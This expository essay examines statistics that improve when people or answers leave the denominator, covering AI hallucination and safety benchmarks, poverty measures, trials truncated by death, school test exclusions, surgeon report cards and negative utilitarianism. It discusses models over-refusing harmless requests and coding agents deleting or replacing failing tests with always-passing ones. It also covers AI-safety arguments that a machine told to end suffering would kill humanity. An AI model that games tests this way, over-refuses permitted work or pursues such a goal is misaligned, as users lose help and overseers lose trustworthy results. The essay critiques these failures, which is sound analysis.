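At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth of 36. They considered this rare in practice because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

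In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored −1 by declining most questions. That was the best score in its size class, but a program that printed nothing would have scored higher. The problem has become less serious for larger models as they have improved. By August 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had an index of 43, far above the score for silence.

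The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which has a different denominator from the error among answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

A system that answers nothing has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible score, because it has no wrong answers and the denominator includes every question it declined. The rate is undefined only for a system that gets everything right. In August, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Artificial Analysis reported in September that its larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly. Its index of −12 implies that it answered about 20% of the full set wrongly, so roughly two thirds of its answers were false. Yet its "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination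 rate) was 78%.

Learning more can even raise the hallucination rate. The system that answered 50 of 100 questions got 4 of them wrong and declined the other 50, so its rate was 4 out of the 54 questions it did not get right, or 7.4%. If it learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 4 wrong answers, but there are now only 14 questions it does not get right, and the rate rises to 28.6%.

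In October 2026 the company released a revised version with harder questions. Three different models led its three measures on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses w points, Fable scores about 68 − 22w and Carbon about 59 − 5w. Fable is therefore ahead only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point.

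### How much a wrong answer should cost

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. A benchmark can then test the same model at several penalties.

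Without the safeguard, the same four models all had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always declined would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right. The instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level, so the models were too confident. The program that always declines is a useful comparison here because it shows that the models' answers lost more points than they gained.

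Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty has a weakness. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary question. A test also needs some questions that the model can answer. Otherwise a model that never answers gets the best possible score whatever the penalty, and the score doesn't show whether the model is cautious or ignorant.

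Publishing the answer rate and the error rate among answers next to any combined score would show readers that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of its questions and that o4-mini got 79% of its answers wrong. Readers could then decide which fault matters more for the task.

### Safety scores and refusal

The goal "no answer helped anyone do harm" has the same form, and a model can meet it by refusing every request. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. One model refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, while a second model refuses all 200.

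| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 5% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 100% |
| All requests handled correctly | 92.5% | 50% |

A safety score that uses only the first row ranks the useless model higher. The rate is defined here because the tester chose the 100 harmful requests and the model cannot remove them from the denominator. The perfect score therefore does not show that the model answered nothing. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

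Bias tests can also reward a model for not answering. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a benchmark on a well-known safety leaderboard, in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. A model that always says "I don't know" gets this right without understanding the story. Adding a sentence that identifies the bomber makes that answer wrong, so a test with both versions can detect a model that always gives it.

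Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for navigating such trade-offs. Chow's reasoning at least makes the choice explicit. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of hH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − h)c, so the model should refuse when:

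h > c/(c + H)

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever h is above 1%. Among requests with a 2% chance of being harmful, it would then refuse 98 harmless ones for every 2 harmful ones, and this would still be better than answering them all. Some over-refusal can therefore be reasonable when the possible harm is severe. But a safety score that leaves out harmless requests sets c to 0, and then any chance of harm is enough reason to refuse.

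## Social statistics that improve when people drop out

A social statistic can improve when people leave the count, even if nobody is trying to improve it. Poverty rates count only living people, and poor people tend to die younger than rich people. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that the death of a poor person reduces poverty under all commonly used measures. The journal version, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007), specifies a death "because of poverty", so poverty that kills people can lower the poverty rate.

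### Why a poor person's death lowers the poverty rate

The simplest measure of poverty is the headcount ratio, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. If q of n people are poor, the ratio is q/n, and a poor person's death lowers it by (n − q)/(n(n − 1)) unless everyone is poor. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a village are poor, and a hard winter kills eight poor people and two others. The poverty rate falls from 20% to 12 out of 90, or 13.3%, although nobody's income has changed. It falls because the poor died at a higher rate than the others. If the winter had killed a tenth of each group, two poor people and eight others, the rate would have stayed at 20%. Worse survival among the poor thus lowers measured poverty, an effect that Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012) call the mortality paradox in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*.

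Many economists prefer measures that also reflect how poor people are. A common family, named FGT after the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, averages each person's shortfall from the poverty line z:

P = (1/n) × the sum, over poor people, of ((z − y)/z)^α

Here y is a person's income. With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, which gives the headcount ratio. With α = 1, a person at half the poverty line counts as 0.5, and a larger α gives more weight to the poorest.

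Kanbur and Mukherjee's claim is too strong for measures of the depth of poverty, which may rise or fall when more poor people die, as Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) explain in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*. Suppose the poverty line is $10 a day, and in a group of ten, one person has $1, one has $9.50 and the rest are above the line. The average shortfall, as a share of the poverty line, is (0.9 + 0.05)/10, or 9.5%. If the person with $9.50 dies, it rises to 10%, because that person's shortfall was only 5%. If the person with $1 dies instead, it falls to 0.6%. The headcount ratio falls from 20% to 11.1% in both cases.

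Adding life expectancy to a poverty index doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Lefebvre and colleagues, a famine lowers life expectancy at once, so the index gets worse, but in later years the index covers only the survivors, who are less deprived than the original population.

The paradox can also mislead a government that wants to reduce poverty among the old. Giving money to poor pensioners lowers the old-age poverty rate, but free health care for people with low incomes can raise it, because more of them live to be old.

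### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy is to keep people in the domain after they die. They choose a normal lifespan L, perhaps 80 years, and count everyone born in the last L years, alive or dead. The limit keeps deaths in the Middle Ages from adding to measured poverty today.

In the simplest version, incomes never change and a new person replaces each one who dies. If people at some income level live l years, each living person at that level counts L/l times, rounded up. Suppose L is 80, the 20 poor villagers can expect to live 40 years, and the other 80 villagers can expect to live 80. Each poor person then counts twice, so the poverty rate is 40 out of 120, or 33.3%, instead of 20%. The rounding is crude, since a person who lives 79 years also counts twice.

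The full version gives each dead person an income for every year between death and age L. Kanbur and Mukherjee require this assigned income to rise with the person's past income and, if the past income was steady, not to exceed it. Someone who was never poor while alive must not become poor after death. An early death doesn't change measured poverty if the assigned income equals the past income, but increases it if the assigned income is lower.

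They illustrate this with two populations and a normal lifespan of 100 years. In one, 20% of people are poor and live 50 years. In the other, 15% are poor and live 30 years. The poor have incomes exactly at the poverty line while alive and an assigned income of zero afterwards, so the whole shortfall comes from the missing years:

20% × (1 − 50/100) = 10%

15% × (1 − 30/100) = 10.5%

The population with fewer poor people now has the higher figure, because its poor die so young.

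Kanbur and Mukherjee acknowledge that the choice of L is arbitrary and that moving it from 80 to 70 could change which population ranks as poorer. For migrants, who leave the count without dying, they suggest assigning an income at the poverty line for the years spent elsewhere, so that those years add nothing to the shortfall.

### How much depends on the assigned income

Lefebvre and colleagues object that these conditions allow too many different incomes, and that the method treats a dead person assigned an income of €5,000 the same as a living person who has €5,000. If an epidemic kills thousands of people and the statistician assigns them their old incomes, measured poverty is the same as if they had lived.

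One proposal is to assign people who die early a "welfare-neutral" income, one so low that a person would be indifferent between living another year on it and dying. A standard formula for how people value income gives an estimate of €284 a year for Belgium, where the poverty line was €10,236. Everyone who dies early then counts as extremely poor, including people who were rich. That is reasonable if early death is a form of poverty, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of income.

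Lefebvre and colleagues estimated how many people are missing by enlarging each income group to the size it would have if its members lived as long as the richest. Among Belgians aged 60 and over, the poverty rate was 20.8%. Adding the missing people with their past incomes raised it to 21.7%, and adding them with the welfare-neutral income raised it to 29.0%.

Even the smaller correction depends on the choice of poverty line. Belgium's line is 60% of the median income, so adding people with low incomes lowers the line. When Lefebvre and colleagues recalculated it, the corrected rate based on past incomes fell to 20.5%, slightly below the uncorrected figure.

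Their later study applied both methods to people aged 60 and over in 11 European countries in 2007. The table shows six of them.

| Country | Usual poverty rate | Missing people added with past income | Missing people added with welfare-neutral income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Hungary | 10.7% | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Italy | 20.8% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
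| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |

Counting the missing people changes these rates by about a percentage point or less in most countries, but treating their deaths as extreme poverty changes the rates far more. The Czech Republic has the lowest usual rate of the 11 countries, but three others have lower rates in the last column. Estonia overtakes Portugal under both methods. The gap between the sexes also reverses in the last column for the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary and Poland. Women in these countries have the higher usual rate, but men die so much earlier that their adjusted rate is higher.

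The number of missing people is an estimate. No tables of life expectancy by income existed for these countries, so Lefèbvre and colleagues started from life expectancy by education and assumed that people rank in much the same order by income as by education. They estimated that a 60-year-old Estonian man could expect to live 11.7 more years in the lowest income group and 21.6 in the highest.

They also prove that the correction makes measured poverty independent of death rates only if the dead are assigned the incomes they would have had if they had lived. Past incomes don't predict these well if many people would have escaped poverty later. Someone who regards early death as a deprivation would instead want measured poverty to rise when more people die young.

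### Counting lost years

Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, think that the income a dead person might have had is irrelevant. They imagine a population with equal numbers of men and women, all of them poor. In the next period, only the women would escape poverty. All the survivors are poor if the women die, and none are if the men die. They judge the first outcome worse, because the same number of people have died and more of the survivors are poor. The two outcomes would be equal on a measure that counts the dead at the incomes they would have had.

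They also reject the common practice of averaging a poverty rate with a death rate. Suppose two children are born each year and nobody lives more than two years. The newborns are never poor, and the three societies below differ only in what has happened to the two one-year-olds. The last two columns use a formula Baland and colleagues propose instead, with two different weights for death.

| One-year-olds | Poor, among the living | Dead, among all four | Simple average | New measure, weight 1 | New measure, weight 2 |
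|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| One poor, one dead | 33% | 25% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Both dead | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Going down the table, one poor child at a time becomes a dead child. The simple average rises after one death and falls after the next, so it treats death as worse than poverty in one case and better in the other. This happens because the poverty rate leaves the dead out of its denominator while the death rate includes them. Baland and colleagues put everyone in the same denominator:

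deprivation = (p + γd)/(f + p + d)

Here p is the number of living people who are poor, f is the number of living people who are not, and d is the number of dead people who would still be below a chosen age had they lived. The weight γ sets how bad a lost year is compared with a year in poverty.

In the version used for real data, d is the number of years lost through this year's deaths. With an age threshold of 50, a death at 30 adds about 20 years to d. This version needs no records of past deaths and responds immediately when death rates change.

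In Botswana, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% in 1990 to 29.5% in 2000. Over the same decade, as HIV spread, life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. With γ = 1 and a threshold of 50, the combined measure was about the same in 2001 as in 1990. Across 113 low- and middle-income countries in 2015, 703 million of 6,010 million people were extremely poor, and deaths before 50 cost 402 million years of life. The combined measure was therefore 17.2% (1,105 million out of 6,412 million), compared with a headcount ratio of 11.7%.

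These results depend on the choice of age threshold and γ. Early death made up 36% of total deprivation in 2015 with a threshold of 50, but would make up more than 60% with a threshold of 80. Baland and colleagues argue that γ should be at least 1, since very few young people would rather be dead than poor. With a lower γ, a policy whose only effect was to delay a poor person's early death by a year would make the measure worse.

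The threshold also brings back the mortality paradox for deaths above it. A death at 60 is not premature if the threshold is 50, so when a poor person of 60 dies, p falls by one and d does not rise. A government could still improve the figure by neglecting its elderly poor. The formula does not distinguish a poor person's early death from a rich person's, although many people would think it worse for the same person to suffer both poverty and an early death. Baland and colleagues reply that death rates by income are often unavailable.

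### Quality of life when patients die during a trial

Doctors face a related problem when they test treatments for fatal diseases. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys a patient's ability to move, and half of patients die within three or four years of the first symptoms. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Ortholand, Lee and Bind, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration requires ALS trials to assess both survival and how well patients function. But a patient who has died has no score for functioning, which statisticians call truncation by death.

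Suppose a trial gives a drug to ten patients and no drug to ten others, and half of each group is frail. Doctors score each patient's quality of life from 0 to 100 after six months and after twelve months.

| Patients | Without the drug, months 6 and 12 | With the drug, months 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 70, 70 | 65, 65 |
| Frail | 40, 10 | 35, dead since month 8 |

The drug lowers every score and kills the frail patients. Whether it looks harmful depends on how the researchers define its effect.

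| What the researchers compare | Without the drug | With the drug | The drug looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of survivors at month 12 | 40 | 65 | Better |
| Average score at month 12 of patients who would survive either way | 70 | 65 | Worse |
| Chance of the better result in a random pair, with death ranked worst | 75% | 25% | Worse |
| Average score while alive | 47.5 | 50 | Better |

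The drug appears to add 25 points because it has removed the patients with the lowest scores. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the survivors in one group are no longer like those in the other. The same effect produces the poverty paradox. *Causal Inference for All* (Zhao, Stensrud and Wang, 2026) calls comparing only survivors a "naive yet common practice".

Comparing only patients who would survive with either treatment correctly shows a loss of five points, because both groups contain the same kind of patient. This comparison is usually called the survivor average causal effect. It leaves out the frail patients, so it doesn't include the deaths. Nobody can see how long a patient would have lived with the other treatment, so researchers need further assumptions to estimate the effect, and a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to the group.

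Researchers can rank death as the worst outcome, then pick one patient from each group at random and compare how they did. In this example, the treated patient does better only when that patient is robust and the untreated one is frail, which happens in a quarter of pairs. This method includes everyone, but Ortholand and colleagues call its ranking a strong assumption, because some patients would prefer a shorter life with less disability. They also warn that comparing random pairs can lead to a different conclusion from comparing each patient with and without the drug. Both comparisons point the same way in this example, but the drug is never better for any individual patient.

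**Outcomes while alive.** A frail patient's average score is 25 without the drug, because it includes the bad score at month 12, and 35 with the drug, because the patient dies before that visit. If the researchers added up the scores instead, the drug would look worse, at 82.5 against 95. But if the score measured something bad, such as days in hospital, the total would favour the treatment that killed patients sooner. Zhao and colleagues note that such comparisons can show a difference even when a treatment affects only survival.

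Some researchers have tried the economists' remedy and assigned a score to the dead, such as the one they would have had if they had lived. Ortholand and colleagues object that in most chronic diseases the same process causes both disability and death. It is hard to say what score an ALS patient would have had if something had prevented death but left the disease unchanged.

Ortholand and colleagues recommend reporting both the effect on patients who would survive with or without the treatment and the effect on average survival time during the trial. In the example, the drug lowers the robust patients' scores by five points and shortens average survival over the year from 12 months to 10. Readers can see both harms without accepting a rule for comparing death with disability.

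To include every patient, Zhao and colleagues divide time instead of people. They compare quality of life during the period when a patient would be alive with either treatment, then separately describe any extra time that one treatment provides. The shared period includes both visits for the robust patients but only month 6 for the frail patients. Averaging each patient's scores over this period gives 55 without the drug and 50 with it. The frail patients' extra time without the drug includes one visit, with a score of 10, and readers can judge how much that time is worth.

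This method uses more of the data than measuring the effect on certain survivors does, but it too depends on how long each patient would have lived with the other treatment. To estimate that, Zhao and colleagues assume, among other things, that one treatment never shortens anyone's life compared with the other, and they acknowledge that some assumptions cannot be tested even in principle. They also offer a measure that avoids comparing a patient's two survival times. It requires imagining that the treatment has two components, one that acts on survival and one that acts on quality of life, and changing only the second. When they reanalysed a prostate cancer trial, they found that different definitions could lead to different conclusions about the treatment.

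### Schools that kept weak pupils out of tests

Schools and hospitals sometimes have a reason to remove people in order to improve a result, whereas nobody does so in the poverty figures or the trial. A pass rate is a share, like the share of people fed, so a school can raise it by excusing pupils who would fail.

In the 1990s, Texas rated schools partly by their pass rates but left out many pupils whom schools had exempted because of a disability or limited English. A school's rating could depend on the results of a single ethnic or income group, so exempting weak pupils from that group helped the rating more than exempting others. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) looked for deliberate exemptions by comparing changes in exemption rates between groups in the same school, between schools, and between periods with different rules. It found that schools exempted more pupils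 when they had a stronger incentive to do so, and described the amount of strategic behaviour as moderate.

*Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2006) examined suspensions in several Florida school districts around the time the state introduced high-stakes tests. It covered 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils and both had test scores from the year before. Schools usually gave the lower-scoring pupil a longer suspension. This gap grew substantially during the testing period, when a suspension could keep a pupil out of a test, but only in the grades that took the tests. If weaker pupils had worse disciplinary records, that could explain a year-round gap but not this growth.

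Schools do not use every available way to remove pupils. Chakrabarti (2013), in *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population*, compared Florida schools just above and below the grade that put them at risk of losing pupils to private schools. Threatened schools moved more pupils into an exempt category for limited English, but the paper found no evidence that they did the same with special education. A likely reason is that pupils with disabilities could use a separate state programme to move to another school, so a school that classified a pupil as disabled risked losing both the pupil and the funding.

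### Surgeons and published death rates

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania soon followed. These report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could still improve the figures by refusing patients they knew had risks that the adjustment missed.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those in other states, by roughly 4% to 5% when measured by their hospital spending in the previous year. The study also followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, to find out whether the policy helped. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so refusing patients could not improve this result. Among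 these patients, costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest, although report cards also helped match patients to suitable hospitals.

In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The survey relied on self-reports and did not count the patients surgeons refused.

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion about New York. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among the state's elderly patients, compared with 19% nationally. Fewer New Yorkers went to other states for the operation, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have it. These last two findings count against a general refusal to operate, but surgeons could still have refused some of the sickest patients while operating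 on more of the others. A fall in deaths among people who had surgery cannot show what happened to those who were turned away.

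## Whether a duty to end suffering would permit ending all life

Published death rates gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients, but nobody argued that surgeons ought to. Moral theories, however, are meant to settle what people ought to do. A theory that judges outcomes only by how much suffering they contain seems to favour a world with nobody in it, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how strongly this counts against the theory.

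### Popper's proposal

In traditional utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. In *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that people who are suffering make a direct appeal for help, while people who are already doing well make no similar appeal for more happiness. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Popper wanted governments to work on poverty, unemployment, war and disease. He distrusted plans for a perfect society, partly because planners tend to treat one generation's misery as a means to a later one's happiness.

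Negative utilitarianism is the view that minimizing suffering is the only duty. But Popper offered minimizing suffering as a guide to public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and listed it with two other principles, tolerance towards the tolerant and resistance to tyranny.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The argument goes like this:

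1. The right act is the available act that leaves the least suffering.
2. If humanity survives, there will be more suffering, at least among people now alive.
3. The weapon works instantly and painlessly, so using it causes no suffering.
4. Afterwards nobody is left to suffer, so there is no further suffering.
5. The ruler therefore has a duty to use the weapon.

Smart thought that using it would obviously be wicked, and so rejected the first premise.

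The empty domain enters at step 4. Future suffering is a sum with one term for each person who lives after the decision:

total suffering = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

No term can be less than 0, so the lowest possible total is 0. The ruler could reach it by making every term 0, which would require a perfect world, or by leaving no terms, since the sum of no numbers is 0. Negative utilitarianism ranks these two outcomes equally, and only the second is within the ruler's power.

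Each death removes a person's future suffering from the total, so the ruler can reduce the total without killing everyone. Smart pointed out that, by this measure, painless murder would benefit its victim. Even a painful murder might, since most people have illness and toothache ahead of them that outweigh the brief pain of a dagger. Unregulated murder would make society chaotic and miserable, but the state could prevent that by licensing murders.

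The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument against his own theory in 1955, according to *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019). In a later version, David Pearce places the weapon in a paradise where the only remaining suffering is mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism still implies that killing everyone there would be right.

### Changing who counts, or what counts as harm

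One reply is to limit the duty to people who exist or will exist, but who will exist depends on what the ruler does, and if the ruler uses the weapon, nobody will. Limiting the duty to a fixed list of everyone alive today wouldn't stop the ruler either, because the duty requires only that nobody on the list suffers, and the dead do not suffer, whereas a list of required tests does stop a coding agent from deleting any of them. Also requiring everyone on the list to be alive would rule out using the weapon, but the duty would then no longer be only about suffering. A fixed list also leaves out future people, so burying waste that will poison a town in 200 years would not violate the duty.

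Another reply is to count death itself as a harm, but a fixed penalty for every death would strengthen the case for using the weapon. The weapon brings forward the deaths of the living, who would die anyway, and prevents the deaths of everyone who would have been born later, so it reduces the total number of deaths.

The penalty therefore has to be for dying early. Suppose 100 people are alive, killing one of them counts as 40 units of harm, and each later life would contain 5 units of suffering. Killing everyone causes 4,000 units of harm and prevents 500 units of suffering for each later generation of 100 people. If there would have been more than eight such generations, the killing prevents more harm than it causes, even without counting the suffering the first 100 people are spared. Counting frustrated preferences raises the same problem. The weapon frustrates the wish of everyone alive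 to go on living, but people in every later generation would have had frustrated wishes too. Either way, the harm of killing people now is limited, while the harm it prevents can grow for as long as humanity would have lasted.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, avoids this sum. This revised version of negative utilitarianism considers the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". When reducing some people's frustration would increase that of others, Häyry defers the case to a fuller ethical analysis. The ruler's weapon would override the autonomy of everyone who wants to live, so the theory does not simply require the ruler to use it. However, this protection comes from refusing to trade one person's needs against another's, which leaves the difficult cases undecided.

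### Forbidding the killing

A rule against killing blocks the argument more directly, and Popper already had something like it in his principles against intolerance and tyranny. Smart admitted that the example "does not quite work" against Popper, because the ruler might count as intolerant or tyrannical. But Smart thought both principles are justified by their consequences. On this view, tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. Smart added that if the principles conflict, anyone who takes the duty to reduce suffering seriously should let it override the others.

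This last step assumes what Smart needs to show. Someone can take all three principles seriously without letting one override the rest, and many people think killing is wrong for reasons other than its consequences. But a theory with three principles is no longer negative utilitarianism, which has only one.

A rule against killing also permits some ways of emptying the world. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would end without anyone violating a right. Someone who objects only to the killing can accept this outcome, but anyone who thinks it would be a great loss has to give some value to the good lives that nobody would live.

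### Accepting the conclusion in theory

Some defenders accept that the ruler should use the weapon but deny that this shows what real people should do. Knutsson collects several practical reasons for denying it. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which lead bad lives, and nobody would be left to help them. If all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. People who want to reduce suffering also need the cooperation of others, who would not cooperate with anyone planning to kill them. An advanced AI used to end humanity could also spread beyond Earth and create far more beings that suffer.

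Knutsson acknowledges considerations on the other side, such as that a surviving humanity might spread into space and take suffering with it. But these replies don't answer Smart's example, because they change it. Smart stipulated that the weapon works, and a theory that would require using it in that case still has to defend that implication.

A related defence is that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the results of each act. On this view, someone with good habits would never consider using the weapon. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory because the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard, even if a person with good habits would not do it. The best habits also differ from person to person, and those of a president or dictator might include being prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. And if people should ever set the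 rules aside and calculate, they should do so when deciding the fate of the world.

J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, keeps only the practical part of Popper's proposal, that relieving misery often deserves priority as a rule of thumb for public policy. His underlying theory is traditional utilitarianism, which also counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson's main argument is that adopting traditional utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem.

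### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a "Replacement Argument" against traditional utilitarianism. If only the total matters, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive, as long as equally happy people take their place. If the newcomers are even slightly happier in total, the killing becomes a duty. Knutsson notes that the academic literature has barely mentioned this argument since, although philosophers still cite the one against negative utilitarianism.

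Suppose a ruler has four options, with these totals of future happiness and suffering:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the world as it is | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Cure diseases | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 150 | 40 | 110 |

A negative utilitarian who counts only suffering would kill everyone, because an empty world contains none. A traditional utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, would score an empty world at 0, below a happy one, and so would gain nothing by emptying the domain. This view would still favor killing everyone in order to replace them with happier beings, much as a coding agent can replace two failing tests with two that always pass.

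Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism also count happiness but give suffering more weight. If each unit of suffering counts w times, the score is happiness minus w times suffering. In the table, replacing everyone scores highest if w is below about 1.7, curing diseases scores highest if w is between 1.7 and 10, and killing everyone scores highest if w is above 10. Weights in the middle range avoid both kinds of killing here, but not in every case. If the newcomers had 150 units of happiness and only 5 of suffering, replacing everyone would score higher than curing diseases at any weight.

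Traditional utilitarianism can also favour killing without replacement, if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer could believe this. Knutsson replies that much less pessimism is enough, because the future total could be negative even if the people alive now are happy. Animals may affect that total. Two experts rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8, but they rated caged hens −8 and −7.

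### Whether the two cases are symmetrical

Knutsson concludes that the threat of mass killing is no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. One objection is that negative utilitarianism calls for killing in more situations, because almost any future contains some suffering, whereas replacement requires a supply of happier beings. Knutsson answers that "more situations" means little unless someone explains how to count them, and that in some situations only traditional utilitarianism requires killing. For example, if the ruler in the table could kill everyone only by also replacing them, a negative utilitarian would cure diseases instead, while a traditional utilitarian would still kill and replace everyone.

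Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something bad is easier to defend than killing to create something good. People accept killing an injured animal to end its suffering, or a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder. These examples do less to justify the ruler's killings than they seem to, because most of the ruler's victims are neither in agony nor dangerous, and in Pearce's paradise none of them is either.

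If a person objects to the killing in Smart's example, the objection applies about equally to both theories, and Knutsson is right that critics have been one-sided. If they object to the loss of all future happiness, the theories differ, because replacement leaves a flourishing world and Smart's weapon leaves nothing. Knutsson treats this complaint as a separate objection, that negative utilitarianism gives too much weight to suffering, and answers it by denying that experiences are ever better than neutral. Readers who think some of their own experiences are better than neutral will still see a difference between the two cases.

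### People below the average

Average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average well-being, faces a similar objection. Suppose four people have well-being of 2, 5, 8 and 9, where any score above 0 means a life worth living. The average is 6. Killing the first person painlessly, with no effect on the others, raises it to 7.3. Killing the second raises it to 8.5, which puts the third below average, and killing the third raises it to 9. The theory therefore favours killing three people whose lives were worth living. It does not favour killing the last person, because the average well-being of an empty group is undefined.

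An average utilitarian can reply that the average should cover everyone who ever lives, for their whole lives. Killing people then doesn't remove them from the domain, just as it doesn't in poverty measures that count the dead. Suppose four people have an average lifetime well-being of 6, and one of them has 2. If that person died with half of their well-being still to come, their total would fall to 1 and the average to 5.75.

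This answers the objection about killing, but births still change the domain and can shift the average. A child with a well-being of 5 would lower an average of 6, so under the theory, the child's good life is a reason not to have the child. And if everyone were in misery, with an average of −10, adding someone at −5 would count as an improvement.

### A machine told to end suffering

Writers on AI safety have used the same example with a machine in place of the ruler. An early case is a joke that John Marlow posted to a mailing list in 2001, in which a computer called HAL announces that its solution to the AIDS epidemic in Africa and the conflicts in the Middle East is to eliminate "carbon-based bipeds". Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Singurapture* that this was "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". Ending disease is a subgoal because people want it for the good of those who might fall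 ill, so a machine that ends disease by killing them defeats the purpose of ending it.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cite the philosopher R. N. Smart and infer that a very powerful machine with the final goal of minimizing human suffering would find a way to kill all humans painlessly. They also object to theories other than negative utilitarianism. A machine built to maximize pleasure, for example, might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single pleasant experience. This resembles the replacement argument. They conclude that no moral theory proposed so far would be safe as a machine's goal, because human values are too complex.

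People often reply that such a capable machine would understand what its designers meant. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* agrees, but argues that understanding would not make the machine care. A machine with the goal of eradicating cancer might kill every living thing while knowing that nobody wanted this. The page compares the machine to people who use contraception. They know that natural selection produced the sex drive because it leads to reproduction, but this gives them no reason to have children.

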